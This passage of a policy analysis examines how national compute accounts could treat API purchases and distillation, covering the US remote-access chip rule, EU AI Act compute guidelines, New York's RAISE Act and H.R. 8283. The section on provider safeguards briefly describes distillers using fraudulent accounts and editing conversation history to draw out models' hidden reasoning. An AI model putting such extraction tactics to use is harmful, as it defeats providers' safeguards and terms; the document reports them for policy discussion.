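The ownership question in these checks covers more companies than the headquarters test. A company based in Singapore with a large Chinese minority shareholder might not be restricted, but the checks would flag it to the seller. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the restriction itself as reaching entities that people or companies in the listed countries own or control, so lawyers differ on how to summarise it. An international account would need a single definition,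 or two states might each claim the other was responsible for the same laboratory.

If a foreign data centre starts providing computing above the threshold to restricted companies after the sale, the Bureau treats the change of use as a new transfer of the chips. The operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing them. WilmerHale adds that data centres run abroad by US companies get no exemption. Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

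The Bureau's January rule on licences for chip exports to China (Federal Register, 2026) already included a condition that the recipient screen customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The November rule makes such checks matter for chips going to any foreign country.

The only exempt use is a commercial recommender system, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. A data centre may provide computing to a restricted company solely for such a system, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement to the Bureau. WilmerHale notes that the definition excludes any system designed or used to generate new content, so a company cannot use the exemption to run a language model that writes text.

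### Whether the rule reaches API calls

The rule plainly covers a Chinese company that rents 800 H100s in Malaysia, but it is much less clear whether it covers one that sends API calls to a model running on the same chips. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't define "remote access", and takes the term generally to mean using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity. API customers use that power too, but only through a model that somebody else controls.

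The control may reach more widely, since it covers indirect access through an intermediary, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Jones Day adds that a licence is required when someone uses remote access to train or supply models that then go to restricted companies. WilmerHale describes the same case, in which a data centre's customer is a permitted company that trains or provides AI models for a restricted one.

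Suppose a French company rents 2,000 H100s in Norway, runs its own model on them and sells API access to a Chinese laboratory. If "providing a model" includes answering API calls, the French company's Chinese sales count toward the threshold. If it means handing over the weights, or running a copy reserved for the customer, ordinary API calls are outside the rule. Neither firm distinguishes between these readings. The recommender exemption confirms that generating text is not an exempt use of computing power, but leaves open whether a company that buys the text has received computing power.

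Even on the wider reading, someone would have to convert API calls into TPP, and there is no settled method. TPP measures how fast chips can work, whereas an API bill measures how much work the customer bought. Take a model that runs on 10,000 H100s, with restricted companies accounting for 5% of its tokens on average and 10% in the busiest hour. The result depends heavily on the method:

- Counting every chip that could answer their calls gives 158 million TPP, about 13 times the threshold, even for a customer that sends one prompt.
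- Counting their average share gives 500 chips, or 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold.
- Counting their share in the busiest hour gives 1,000 chips, or 15.8 million TPP, which is above it.

Average use seems the most sensible measure for an account, since it reflects the compute that customers received. But it would leave out nearly all laboratories that buy answers for training. Epoch AI estimates that a 500-token answer occupies an H100 for about a second. At that rate, restricted companies would have to buy around 65 million such answers every day to keep 758 chips busy. A laboratory could collect a very large training set in a week without its average use over a year reaching that level. Restricted companies' purchases count together, so a popular provider might still exceed the threshold through many small customers.

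Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and the method of adding up sites, so the final version may be clearer. The current version has a workable way to assign a customer to a state but lacks a workable unit for measuring the model outputs that customer buys.

The Commerce Department has also restricted API access to models directly. In a June 2026 letter, it treated remote access to certain advanced models through an API as a controlled "release", according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). This approach regulates access to the model, regardless of how much compute the customer uses. The November rule, by contrast, removed the Diffusion Rule's control on the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

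### Chips inside the United States

Data centres on US soil appear to fall outside the November rule, although they may be the most obvious place for a foreign laboratory to buy model outputs. This is because Section 744.24 applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and a chip that a US company installs in Virginia has undergone none of these. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* also points to the rule's references to a "foreign data center" and to data centres outside the United States. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) likewise describes the control as applying to operators of advanced chips at non-US data centres.

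A consumption account would add the compute used by a Chinese laboratory's calls to China's total whether the calls ran in Virginia or Malaysia. Under the US rule, the same company's service could be covered in Malaysia but not in Virginia, and a provider that routes requests worldwide might move the same customer's calls between the two.

The rescinded Diffusion Rule partly addressed computing inside the United States. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* describes a warning sign for US cloud companies that train an advanced model for the US subsidiary of a foreign company and then transfer the weights to it. The guidance concerned diversion of a finished model, so it would not have counted ordinary API calls either.

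### The dispute over legal authority

It is uncertain whether the Bureau had the power to issue all of this. From 2009 it had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, and companies came to rely on that advice. WilmerHale argues that the new rule appears to expand the Bureau's authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, because it regulates both the export of chips and a service that non-US companies provide outside the United States.

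The Bureau answers by treating the rule as still being about goods. The chips remain subject to US export law after they leave the country, and changing their use counts as a transfer. On this view, a Malaysian operator needs a licence because of what it does with US-controlled hardware. Whether that is enough may depend on whether a court will read "transfer" broadly enough to cover a machine that never moves or changes owner.

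The Bureau also claims that part of the restriction is not new. A 2023 rule required a licence for exports of advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, and the Bureau now reads this as covering chips in a third country when a restricted company uses more than 50% of the data centre's compute. It says companies that broke the rule under this reading should report themselves. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* mocks the idea that the prohibition existed all along, and Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's claims about past arrangements contestable.

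The rule's origin has added to the doubts. In its press release, the Bureau attributes the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, as saying "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The rule's origin suggests that the Bureau may not defend or enforce it with much enthusiasm, though it doesn't make the rule unlawful.

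Congress could settle the question of authority with the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the government restrict foreign adversaries' access to technologies, including AI chips, through cloud computing services. The Bureau had argued for the bill, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the Bureau thought it needed new powers. The bill had some bipartisan support but had not become law when WilmerHale wrote on 18 November 2026. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

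## Counting only compute that produces training data

A full consumption account would count as Swiss the compute behind every translation and bug fix that Swiss firms buy from a model service in Sweden. A narrower account would count as Swiss only the compute used to generate answers that a Swiss laboratory uses to train a model, and would leave the ordinary use with Sweden.

The formula for a consumption account still applies, but both corrections now cover only answers that become training data. If only 6 of the 30 units that State A bought abroad in the earlier example produced training data, its total would be 46 instead of 70, and the other 24 units would count toward the totals of the states that hosted them.

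The main advantage of this account is that nobody has to trace every call. Only laboratories that train models would report, and they already hold the evidence, because they cannot train on answers without storing them. As in a consumption account, the host country would subtract the compute from its total only after the laboratory's country had added it to its own. Ordinary foreign customers would still use up part of a small host country's allowance, so this account only partly resolves that complaint.

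Supporters could also argue that a limit on AI development should count whatever goes into building a model. Ten million worked solutions can be used to train a stronger model, unlike a translated contract. Counting the compute used to generate training data abroad would also treat it the same as compute used for that purpose at home, which a territorial account already counts against the laboratory's state.

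No government or researcher appears to have proposed that national totals count only compute that produces training data. The European Union, however, requires developers to count some of the compute used to generate training data toward an individual model's total.

### What the EU counts

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft and attack. One of the Act's recitals (explanatory passages that precede the rules) lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward the compute total. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate that total.

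| Compute spent on | Counts toward 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data for the model | Yes |
| Generating samples that the developer then discards | Yes |
| Generating private data that the developer bought | Apparently yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Experiments in data generation that fail | No |
| Training the teacher | No |
| Evaluating the finished model | No |

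The key wording is that "the forward passes used to generate the data, including discarded data, should be included". A forward pass is one run through a model from input to output, so when the model is accessed through an API, this is serving compute. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed them to find the 10.

The guidelines' general rule is to include "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". They don't distinguish between data that a developer generated and data that it bought, so the rule seems to cover answers from somebody else's API. But the Commission doesn't state this outright, and a developer could argue that the seller's compute isn't its own.

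Public synthetic data is exempt because it may be impossible to tell from other public data. This makes sense for a developer that has copied text from the web, but a laboratory might also be able to buy private answers, publish them and claim the exemption. A national account could prevent this by counting the compute toward the laboratory that paid for the answers, whether or not it later published them. The same rule would determine where to count the compute when several laboratories train on one set of answers. The EU's method would count that compute again for each model, but a national account should count it once.

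The EU also excludes the compute used to train the teacher model when a laboratory buys the model's answers to train on. If the laboratory instead starts from the teacher's weights, the compute used to train those weights counts.

The guidelines are a useful but limited precedent. Private synthetic data counts only toward the 10^25 threshold. For the lower figure of 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission uses to judge whether a model is general-purpose, developers count only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. A national account would need to cover smaller laboratories than the 10^25 test does. The guidelines are also not binding, although the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. It has had the power to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

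### The case for leaving synthetic data out

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an expert study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends a different rule. It would count a computation if it updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. Producing a file of finished answers does neither. Another laboratory could train on the file just as well, so the study compares it to a file of human writing, whose production nobody counts.

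Their example of data that should count is AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that learned by playing against itself. They estimate that it took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and about 10^11 to train on it. The moves were useful mainly to that program at that stage of its training. The example is extreme, because the program searched through many possible futures before each move, but it shows that producing training data can take hundreds of times as much compute as learning from it. A state trying to avoid a limit would want to move the data production abroad.

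Erben and colleagues also want to treat companies that generate their own synthetic data the same as companies that buy it, so their scheme counts the compute for neither. A national account automatically counts domestic compute, so equal treatment there means adding the compute used to produce purchased data.

Another of their suggestions, that developers could skip detailed tracking of activities that together use less than 20% of total training compute, would be harder to adopt. In a national account, it could remove most purchases of training data. Even phi-4, whose developers relied unusually heavily on synthetic data, would be close to the 20% cutoff. The rule makes more sense for finding the few models above a threshold, where a 20% error rarely matters.

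*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unnamed industry respondent's submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objects that it is "technically infeasible" to isolate the compute behind the synthetic portions of a dataset. It adds that developers rarely use a whole generated dataset, so the compute has no direct connection to what ends up in the final mixture. The objection is fair for a company that generates many datasets on its own cluster and mixes parts of them, but weaker for a laboratory that buys answers and has a bill for them. The Commission's treatment of discarded samples also answers part of the objection, since the developer doesn't need to know which answers were kept.

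### American rules on distilled models

New York's RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most advanced models, originally covered distillation explicitly. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), a "frontier model" was one trained with more than 10^26 operations, or one made from such a model by "knowledge distillation" if the compute for the distillation cost over $5 million. The definition of distillation included training a smaller model on a larger one's output, so it would have covered training on answers bought through an API.

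The $5 million test had a practical advantage, because a laboratory knows what it spent even when it does not know how large the teacher model is. But prices per token change, so the same amount of distillation could fall below the threshold after a price cut.

Legislators have since removed the clause. The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the new definition follows California's and drops both the distillation clause and a separate $100 million cost test. A student model is therefore no longer covered just because its teacher was a frontier model. The removal is only weak evidence that the clause was unworkable, since New York was bringing its law as a whole closer to California's.

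The federal government's rescinded AI Diffusion Rule also used a training-compute threshold, set at 10^26 operations, in an export category called ECCN 4E091. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes the category as a control on the unreleased weights of certain advanced models. The count appears to have covered the model's own training, including later fine-tuning, but not the preparation of its data. If so, purchased answers would have added nothing to the student's count.

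The Diffusion Rule also gave individual countries an allocation of chip capacity, measured in TPP. The Bureau counted the chips it licensed against the allocation of the country that hosted them, unless their owner had a special authorisation with its own allocation. So even this rule, which came close to a national limit, counted chips by location.

### Reporting without knowing the teacher's size

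Under the narrower account, the student model's developer would file one line for each teacher model it used. The number of tokens is the easy part to fill in, because API replies include it and invoices give the total. It should cover every answer the developer bought to build the training set, including those it discarded, and any hidden reasoning text that the provider billed for but didn't return.

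Compute per token is harder to estimate when the teacher's size is secret. The laboratory could use a published estimate, but these are often very uncertain. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o was so wide that two laboratories using it in good faith could report figures that differ by a factor of four. The European Commission asks developers to document their assumptions and expects their estimates to be accurate to within 30%, in their best judgement. Outside estimates of a secret model's size will often be less accurate than that.

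One response is to excuse laboratories from counting compute they cannot know about. In a consultation draft, the AI Office (2025), the European Commission's AI regulator, proposed that companies modifying other firms' models add the original model's training compute only if they know it or "can reasonably be expected to know" it. This may be fair to a small company facing an unexpected legal duty, but it would be a poor rule for a national account, because laboratories would benefit from not asking and the compute used to produce answers from the most secretive providers would count as zero.

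A fixed factor per token would work better. An international body could publish a standard rate for each size class, like the one suggested for consumption accounts, and set a high rate for models whose providers disclose nothing. Laboratories that wanted a lower rate would then press their providers to declare a class. Alternatively, providers could give inspectors the real figure in confidence, and the laboratory would report only its tokens. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* describes a similar arrangement in a draft EU code of practice, under which providers would disclose training compute to regulators but not to companies that build on their models.

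Here is one line of such a report. All the numbers are invented.

| Teacher | Answers bought | Answers used in training | Tokens bought | Standard FLOP per token | Compute to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model M, size undisclosed | 60 million | 15 million | 6 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^11 | 1.2 × 10^22 |

Each answer averages 1,000 tokens, including its prompt. The standard rate assumes 100 billion active parameters and two FLOP per parameter per token. At that rate, the 60 billion tokens in all the answers take 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which the laboratory's state adds to its total. If the rate assumed 400 billion active parameters, the state would add 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

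Suppose the student has 70 billion parameters and is trained once on each of the 15 million chosen answers. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so this step uses 6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 billion tokens, or 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP. Generating the purchased answers therefore took about twice as much compute as this training step.

The line doesn't show which country's chips did the work. If the provider routes requests among several countries, it would have to tell each host how much to subtract, perhaps in proportion to that host's share of the provider's traffic. Until it did, the compute would appear in both the host's total and the customer's. That would overstate the world total, which is probably a safer mistake than leaving the compute out.

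### Undeclared answers and changed labels

A weakness of this account is that it relies on laboratories to report themselves. Commercial providers commonly forbid customers to use a model's answers to train competing models. A laboratory that has broken those terms, perhaps through fraudulent accounts like those Anthropic described, would have to admit it in its report. The laboratories that worry governments most may therefore be the least likely to report anything.

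Confidentiality might help a little. Tax authorities can demand tax on illegal income without requiring the taxpayer to confess to the police, and an inspectorate could similarly promise not to pass declarations to providers. But the laboratory's own government also benefits from a low figure, so it may not press hard for declarations. Undeclared compute would stay in the host's total, so the world total would still be right, but the customer's state would benefit from compute that isn't counted in its own total.

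A laboratory might also buy answers for a customer-service desk in spring and train on the saved transcripts in autumn. The charge should therefore apply when the answers first enter a training run, whatever purpose the laboratory stated when it bought them. The US remote-access rule relies on a stated purpose when it exempts commercial recommender systems, but a recommender is easier to recognise than transcripts that somebody may train on later.

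Exemptions create more opportunities to undercount. The EU requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. *What is the Content Training Summary Template?*, a guide from the compliance company ISMS.online, says the template's synthetic-data category leaves out AI models used "to clean or enrich data". A laboratory could have a teacher rewrite a million web pages in clearer prose and call this cleaning, although rewriting would take about as much compute per token as writing new text. Under the Commission's compute guidelines, a laboratory might exclude a large batch of poor answers by describing it as a failed experiment. A national account would need to count all text that a model wrote for training, with as few exceptions as possible.

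Some uses of a model add little or nothing to the training data. A teacher model that grades a student model's attempts may read thousands of tokens and return a single score. A programmer can use an API to write better training software, which improves the student without adding to its data. The European Commission excludes compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans" and might treat coding help the same way, though its guidelines don't discuss it.

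### Inspecting the training data

Supporters can reply that inspectors can check a laboratory's account by examining its training data. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would already give an international technical body access to the data for larger training runs. Inspectors could ask where each file came from and compare the files with invoices. If the provider cooperated, they could also search its logs for samples of the text.

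Public disclosure would give them something to check against. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, developers must state whether they used synthetic data from other AI models and, if so, name those models. A laboratory that sells its model in the EU and hides a teacher model would be making a false public statement as well as a false report to the account.

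Inspecting the training file would still miss discarded answers, which it doesn't contain. In the invented example, an inspector with the file but not the bill would find only 15 million of the 60 million answers and understate the compute by a factor of four. Erben and colleagues warn that it is difficult to audit a dataset for synthetic text and guess which model wrote it. Ordinary web text now includes a good deal of machine writing, so finding some in the file is weak evidence that the developer used a model to generate training data.

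The size of training datasets also makes the answers hard to find. One of the small language models that the Commission uses to illustrate its method was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, and the 15 billion tokens in the example would be less than half a percent of that. Laboratories often keep fine-tuning data in separate files, which would make the search easier, but a dishonest laboratory could mix the answers into its general text, paraphrase them or have another model translate them. It could also delete the real file and hand over a clean one. Proving that a model was produced from a given file could mean repeating at least part of the training.

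The student's performance may be a better clue. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate models that do unusually well for their declared compute, and a student that learned from a much stronger teacher would probably be such an outlier. Their other main check compares a compute estimate based on the developer's hardware with one based on the model's size and training tokens. It would not catch purchased answers, because the developer's own chips never generated them. Erben and colleagues also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, who might be the only people outside management to know where a file came from. An unusually strong result would justify examining a laboratory's files and bills, though a more efficient training method could also produce such a result.

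## Restricting the transfer of capability instead of counting compute

All the accounts described so far measure API calls in FLOP, which can be a poor guide to what a laboratory gained. The Shanghai researchers who trained a Qwen model on answers from OpenAI's o1 selected only about 5,000 of them. Even if each answer took 100 times the 10^14 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for a typical one, all 5,000 would have taken 5 × 10^19 FLOP, 1/200 of the smallest training run that MIRI's draft treaty would monitor. The purchase would add very little to a national account, however much the Qwen model learned from it.

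A different approach is to restrict who may buy outputs from the strongest models and who may train on them, without counting FLOP. It treats the transfer of capability as the concern and the computation behind it as mattering little. FDD Action (2026), a US advocacy group, calls distillation a loophole that lets China get round chip controls by copying closed US models instead of training its own. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, made a similar complaint at a conference on 15 July, saying that distillation means "extracting the most valuable IP from the models" and that the US lead would be longer without it.

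Neither discussed national compute accounts. They want to protect US companies and a US lead, so treating their view as an alternative to counting compute goes beyond what they argued.

### What providers can do themselves

Providers restrict distillation through their contracts. According to the Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, OpenAI's terms limit the use of its answers to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms prohibit training a competing system without permission. Providers can also refuse to serve whole countries. Anthropic, for example, restricts access to Claude from China.

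In February 2026, three US developers reported that others were getting round such limits. OpenAI told the House select committee on China that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had written code to collect its models' answers for distillation. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts, and Google described similar attempts on its Gemini models. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) covers all three disclosures. Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit when Lichtenberg's *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (2026) covered its accusation. A contract claim would probably be hard to pursue against foreign companies that had signed up under false names.

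Technical safeguards make the answers less useful as training data. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), some distillers try to get the teacher's step-by-step reasoning as well as its final answer, and Anthropic's models now summarise their reasoning instead of showing it in full. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic also stopped letting users edit a conversation's history, which they could do to draw out the reasoning.

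Some evidence suggests that safeguards against distillation slow developers down. The Chinese company Z.AI, also called Zhipu, missed its planned November release of the GLM-5.5 model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who blamed the delay partly on better safeguards. This is one anonymous account, and Z.AI did release a smaller update, GLM-5.4, on 23 November.

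Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, expects safeguards to have an effect sooner than limits on chips. He told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that safeguards interfere with post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model for particular tasks, and so affect the smaller releases between flagship models. Limits on remote computing would mainly affect the large pre-training runs behind the flagships. If he is right, controls on answers cannot replace controls on compute, because a laboratory needs both answers and compute at different stages.

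Safeguards also cannot protect text that has already left the provider. Tom's Hardware describes developers buying logs of conversations that legitimate customers had with US models. In a joint report with the select committee on China on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American firms were helping supply the data that trains Chinese models.

### Whether distillation is illegal

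Distillation is not illegal in itself. Anthropic has called it "a widely used and legitimate training method", and Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, notes that every AI laboratory uses it. US companies may also learn from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the US company Thinking Machines used several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its own.

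A provider that claims distillation is theft has to identify what was stolen. The weights never left its servers, and the answers are hard to claim as property because OpenAI's terms, for example, have long assigned whatever rights the company has in an answer to the user who asked for it. US copyright law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025. A Beijing court recognised copyright in an AI-generated picture in 2023, but awarded it to the person who had written the prompts. By that reasoning, a laboratory that distils a model might own the answers it collected, though the contract could still limit how it uses them.

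Trade-secret law is another possibility, but Just Security's essay calls it an open question whether systematically extracted outputs qualify. The law protects information that its owner keeps confidential, and a provider sells its answers to anyone with an account. The claim would be stronger for hidden reasoning, which providers try to keep from customers. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised computer access, fits the use of fake credentials better. It would probably not help against a laboratory that opened an account honestly and then ignored the terms. A US indictment would also be hard to enforce against people in China. The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) writes in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* that the White House, in its memorandum NSTM-4, judged both kinds of law inadequate for large-scale extraction.

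US developers trained their own models on other people's work without permission and defend this as fair use, which makes it hard to explain why another company may not learn from answers it has paid for. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries.

The best reply is that the laboratory did wrong by obtaining the answers through deception. A customer who creates thousands of false accounts has deceived the seller, whether or not training on the text is wrong. Fedasiuk would therefore punish industrial-scale fraud but not distillation itself. He considers a ban on distillation unenforceable because any customer can turn the answers it receives into training data.

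### Threats of sanctions

Sanctions would not require the US government to prove theft in court. Suppliers need a licence to sell US-controlled goods to foreign companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List. To add a company, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that its activities threaten national security or foreign policy.

Just Security's essay proposes penalizing laboratories that extract capability from US models through APIs, largely by cutting off their compute. The government would first list DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The president would then declare a national emergency over the extraction, which would let him stop US cloud companies from renting the three laboratories computing power for training. Officials could also freeze the assets of individual executives and of the proxy services that sold access. If the laboratories continued,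 the government would cut them off from the US financial system.

Zhipu's case suggests that listing a company may not be enough. The department listed it in January 2025 over its work for the Chinese military, but VOA reports that Anthropic still named it in September 2026 among the developers behind unauthorised distillation. Other listed Chinese technology companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks and carried on, according to research cited in the Just Security essay.

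US officials have threatened sanctions for months. The Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026) reported that the administration promised in April to crack down on foreign companies that exploit US models. On 21 July, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". The next day, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model. Moonshot denies that K3's gains came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture. On 23 July, Bessent wrote that when covert, industrial-scale distillation amounts to intellectual-property theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table".

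US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation in September, the same month that Anthropic made new accusations. OpenAI has reported disrupting an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot. But Zhou found that by mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation.

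Diplomacy probably explains some of this restraint. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) says the White House held back a listing to avoid raising tensions before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping. The two presidents met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account of the talks included a promise of more cooperation on AI and drug controls, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government appears to have announced a decision on distillation.

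After the summit, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, and six affiliates to the Entity List. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* attributes the listing to the suspected diversion of AI chips to China. The trade truce between the US and China runs until 10 January 2027, which gives both countries a reason to avoid new sanctions before then.

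### H.R. 8283

Congress has been considering a more formal process. Republican Representative Bill Huizenga introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 15 April. His cosponsor, John Moolenaar, chairs the select committee on China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, without dissent according to 何.

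The bill as introduced defines a "model extraction attack" as taking a closed US model's capabilities without authorisation to train or improve another model. The laboratory must also have bypassed access controls or geographic limits, used fraudulent or unauthorised credentials, or broken terms that specifically prohibit training on the outputs. Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, their focus on particular skills, the use of coordinated accounts, or timing that matches another model's development.

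The State Department would have 180 days to identify the attackers and would publish a list of their names. Officials from several agencies would then vote on whether to add companies to the Entity List, along with affiliates in which those companies own at least half. The vote would cover only attacks after the first assessment, which excludes the conduct that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in February. The president could still freeze a laboratory's assets for earlier attacks.

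The bill is aimed mainly at companies that are headquartered in China or Russia, or whose ultimate parent is. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses much the same test for remote access to chips. But the bill's definition also covers any foreign company that carries out an extraction attack, so a French laboratory could be listed too.

*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), an estimate by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), puts the cost of running this system at $35 million up to 2031, with work equivalent to five full-time employees. CBO expects the bill to affect very few additional people and companies. The cost is low partly because AI companies would do most of the detection themselves.

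Critics object most strongly to the bill's reliance on terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. Two laboratories could do the same thing and only one face sanctions, because its provider had stricter terms. 何 reports a proposal that sanctions require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. Critics also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence against each listed company, since it might otherwise rely on accusations from the company's competitors.

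The bill had not become law by mid-November, when a student article, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), urged Congress to pass it. Like the Remote Access Security Act, it will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties want tighter chip controls in the year-end defence bill, but it is unclear whether the defence bill will also include H.R. 8283. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, will decide what to take up next year.

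A separate bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the US standards agency NIST work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that a Republican and a Democrat in the House introduced it on 22 October. A committee had approved sanctions for such attacks six months earlier, but Congress was still seeking a definition of them.

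### The Chinese position

Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard way to develop AI. A US official told Reuters that Commerce Department officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July and warned that collecting US models' output could in some cases be intellectual-property theft. According to the official, the Chinese side said it was open to acting against theft but made no concrete commitment. China's Cyberspace Administration did not comment. In public, China has rejected the US accusations and promised countermeasures if the United States uses them to "contain" Chinese development, according to Tom's Hardware.

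The defence has some merit, since US companies also use distillation. People who know the Chinese developers' work told Reuters that it was only one reason for the developers' progress. A rule that US officials write, US companies help to enforce and the US government applies mainly to China and Russia would naturally look to Beijing like another attempt to preserve a US lead. Chhabra and FDD Action more or less say that this is its purpose.

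Chinese policy encourages distillation, though the documents Reuters reviewed contain no instruction to distil American models. In January 2026, eight government agencies published a package on AI in manufacturing that supports model training, fine-tuning and distillation for industrial use. Shanghai and Shenzhen have encouraged techniques that reduce the need for computing power. The aim is to put small, cheap models into factories, and a company could follow this policy by distilling a large Chinese model.

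In practice, some have used US models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other records and found that this had spread from universities into industry. Alibaba's researchers, for example, described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. The House committees take a much harsher view and accuse Beijing of "using stolen intelligence to close the gap".

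Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator in recent months how to tell ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its output, according to one person familiar with the discussions. China has not published an answer, and the US government has not settled on one. Bessent and the Chinese officials in Chengdu both treated intellectual-property theft as the point at which a government should act, so they agree on the principle but could still disagree about almost every case.

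### Restriction as a substitute for an account

Restricting transfers has advantages over counting compute. A government doesn't need to know how large the teacher model is, which country's chips served a request, or how to divide a batch's compute among customers. It can act on a few thousand valuable answers whose compute would be negligible in a total of 10^24 FLOP. It can also act alone, as the Commerce Department did in June when it treated API access to certain advanced models as a controlled release.

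But H.R. 8283 is a unilateral restriction, and it protects only closed models that US companies own. A laboratory could buy answers from a strong French model, or download an open-weight model and generate the answers at home. In an agreement on compute, every party would want the same protection and the same duties, and other states have no reason to accept a list that the US State Department draws up. They also could not rely on the restriction, since Washington can hold back a listing before a summit or trade it for something else.

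The United States and China could in principle each agree to punish their own laboratories for account fraud against the other's providers. This would be consistent with what both governments have said about theft. It would require a shared definition of the offense and a way for a provider to give evidence to a foreign government without revealing how it detects fraud. No such proposal appears to be under discussion.

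A larger problem for a compute limit is that training on purchased answers remains lawful when the provider permits it. H.R. 8283 excludes any training that follows the provider's terms or has the owner's consent. Suppose the Swiss laboratory has a provider's permission to train on 100 million purchased answers, which take about 10^22 FLOP to generate. No sanction applies because there was no fraud or theft, and without an account nobody records the compute in Switzerland's total.

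Focusing on fraud, as Fedasiuk recommends, makes the law clearer but does not narrow this gap. A laboratory learns as much from an answer it bought honestly as from one it bought through a fake account. If states limit compute because they fear what a rival could build, honest purchases matter just as much. The provider's state could close the gap by banning sales to the rival, but it would have little reason to do so for a friendly country, and its companies would lose the income.

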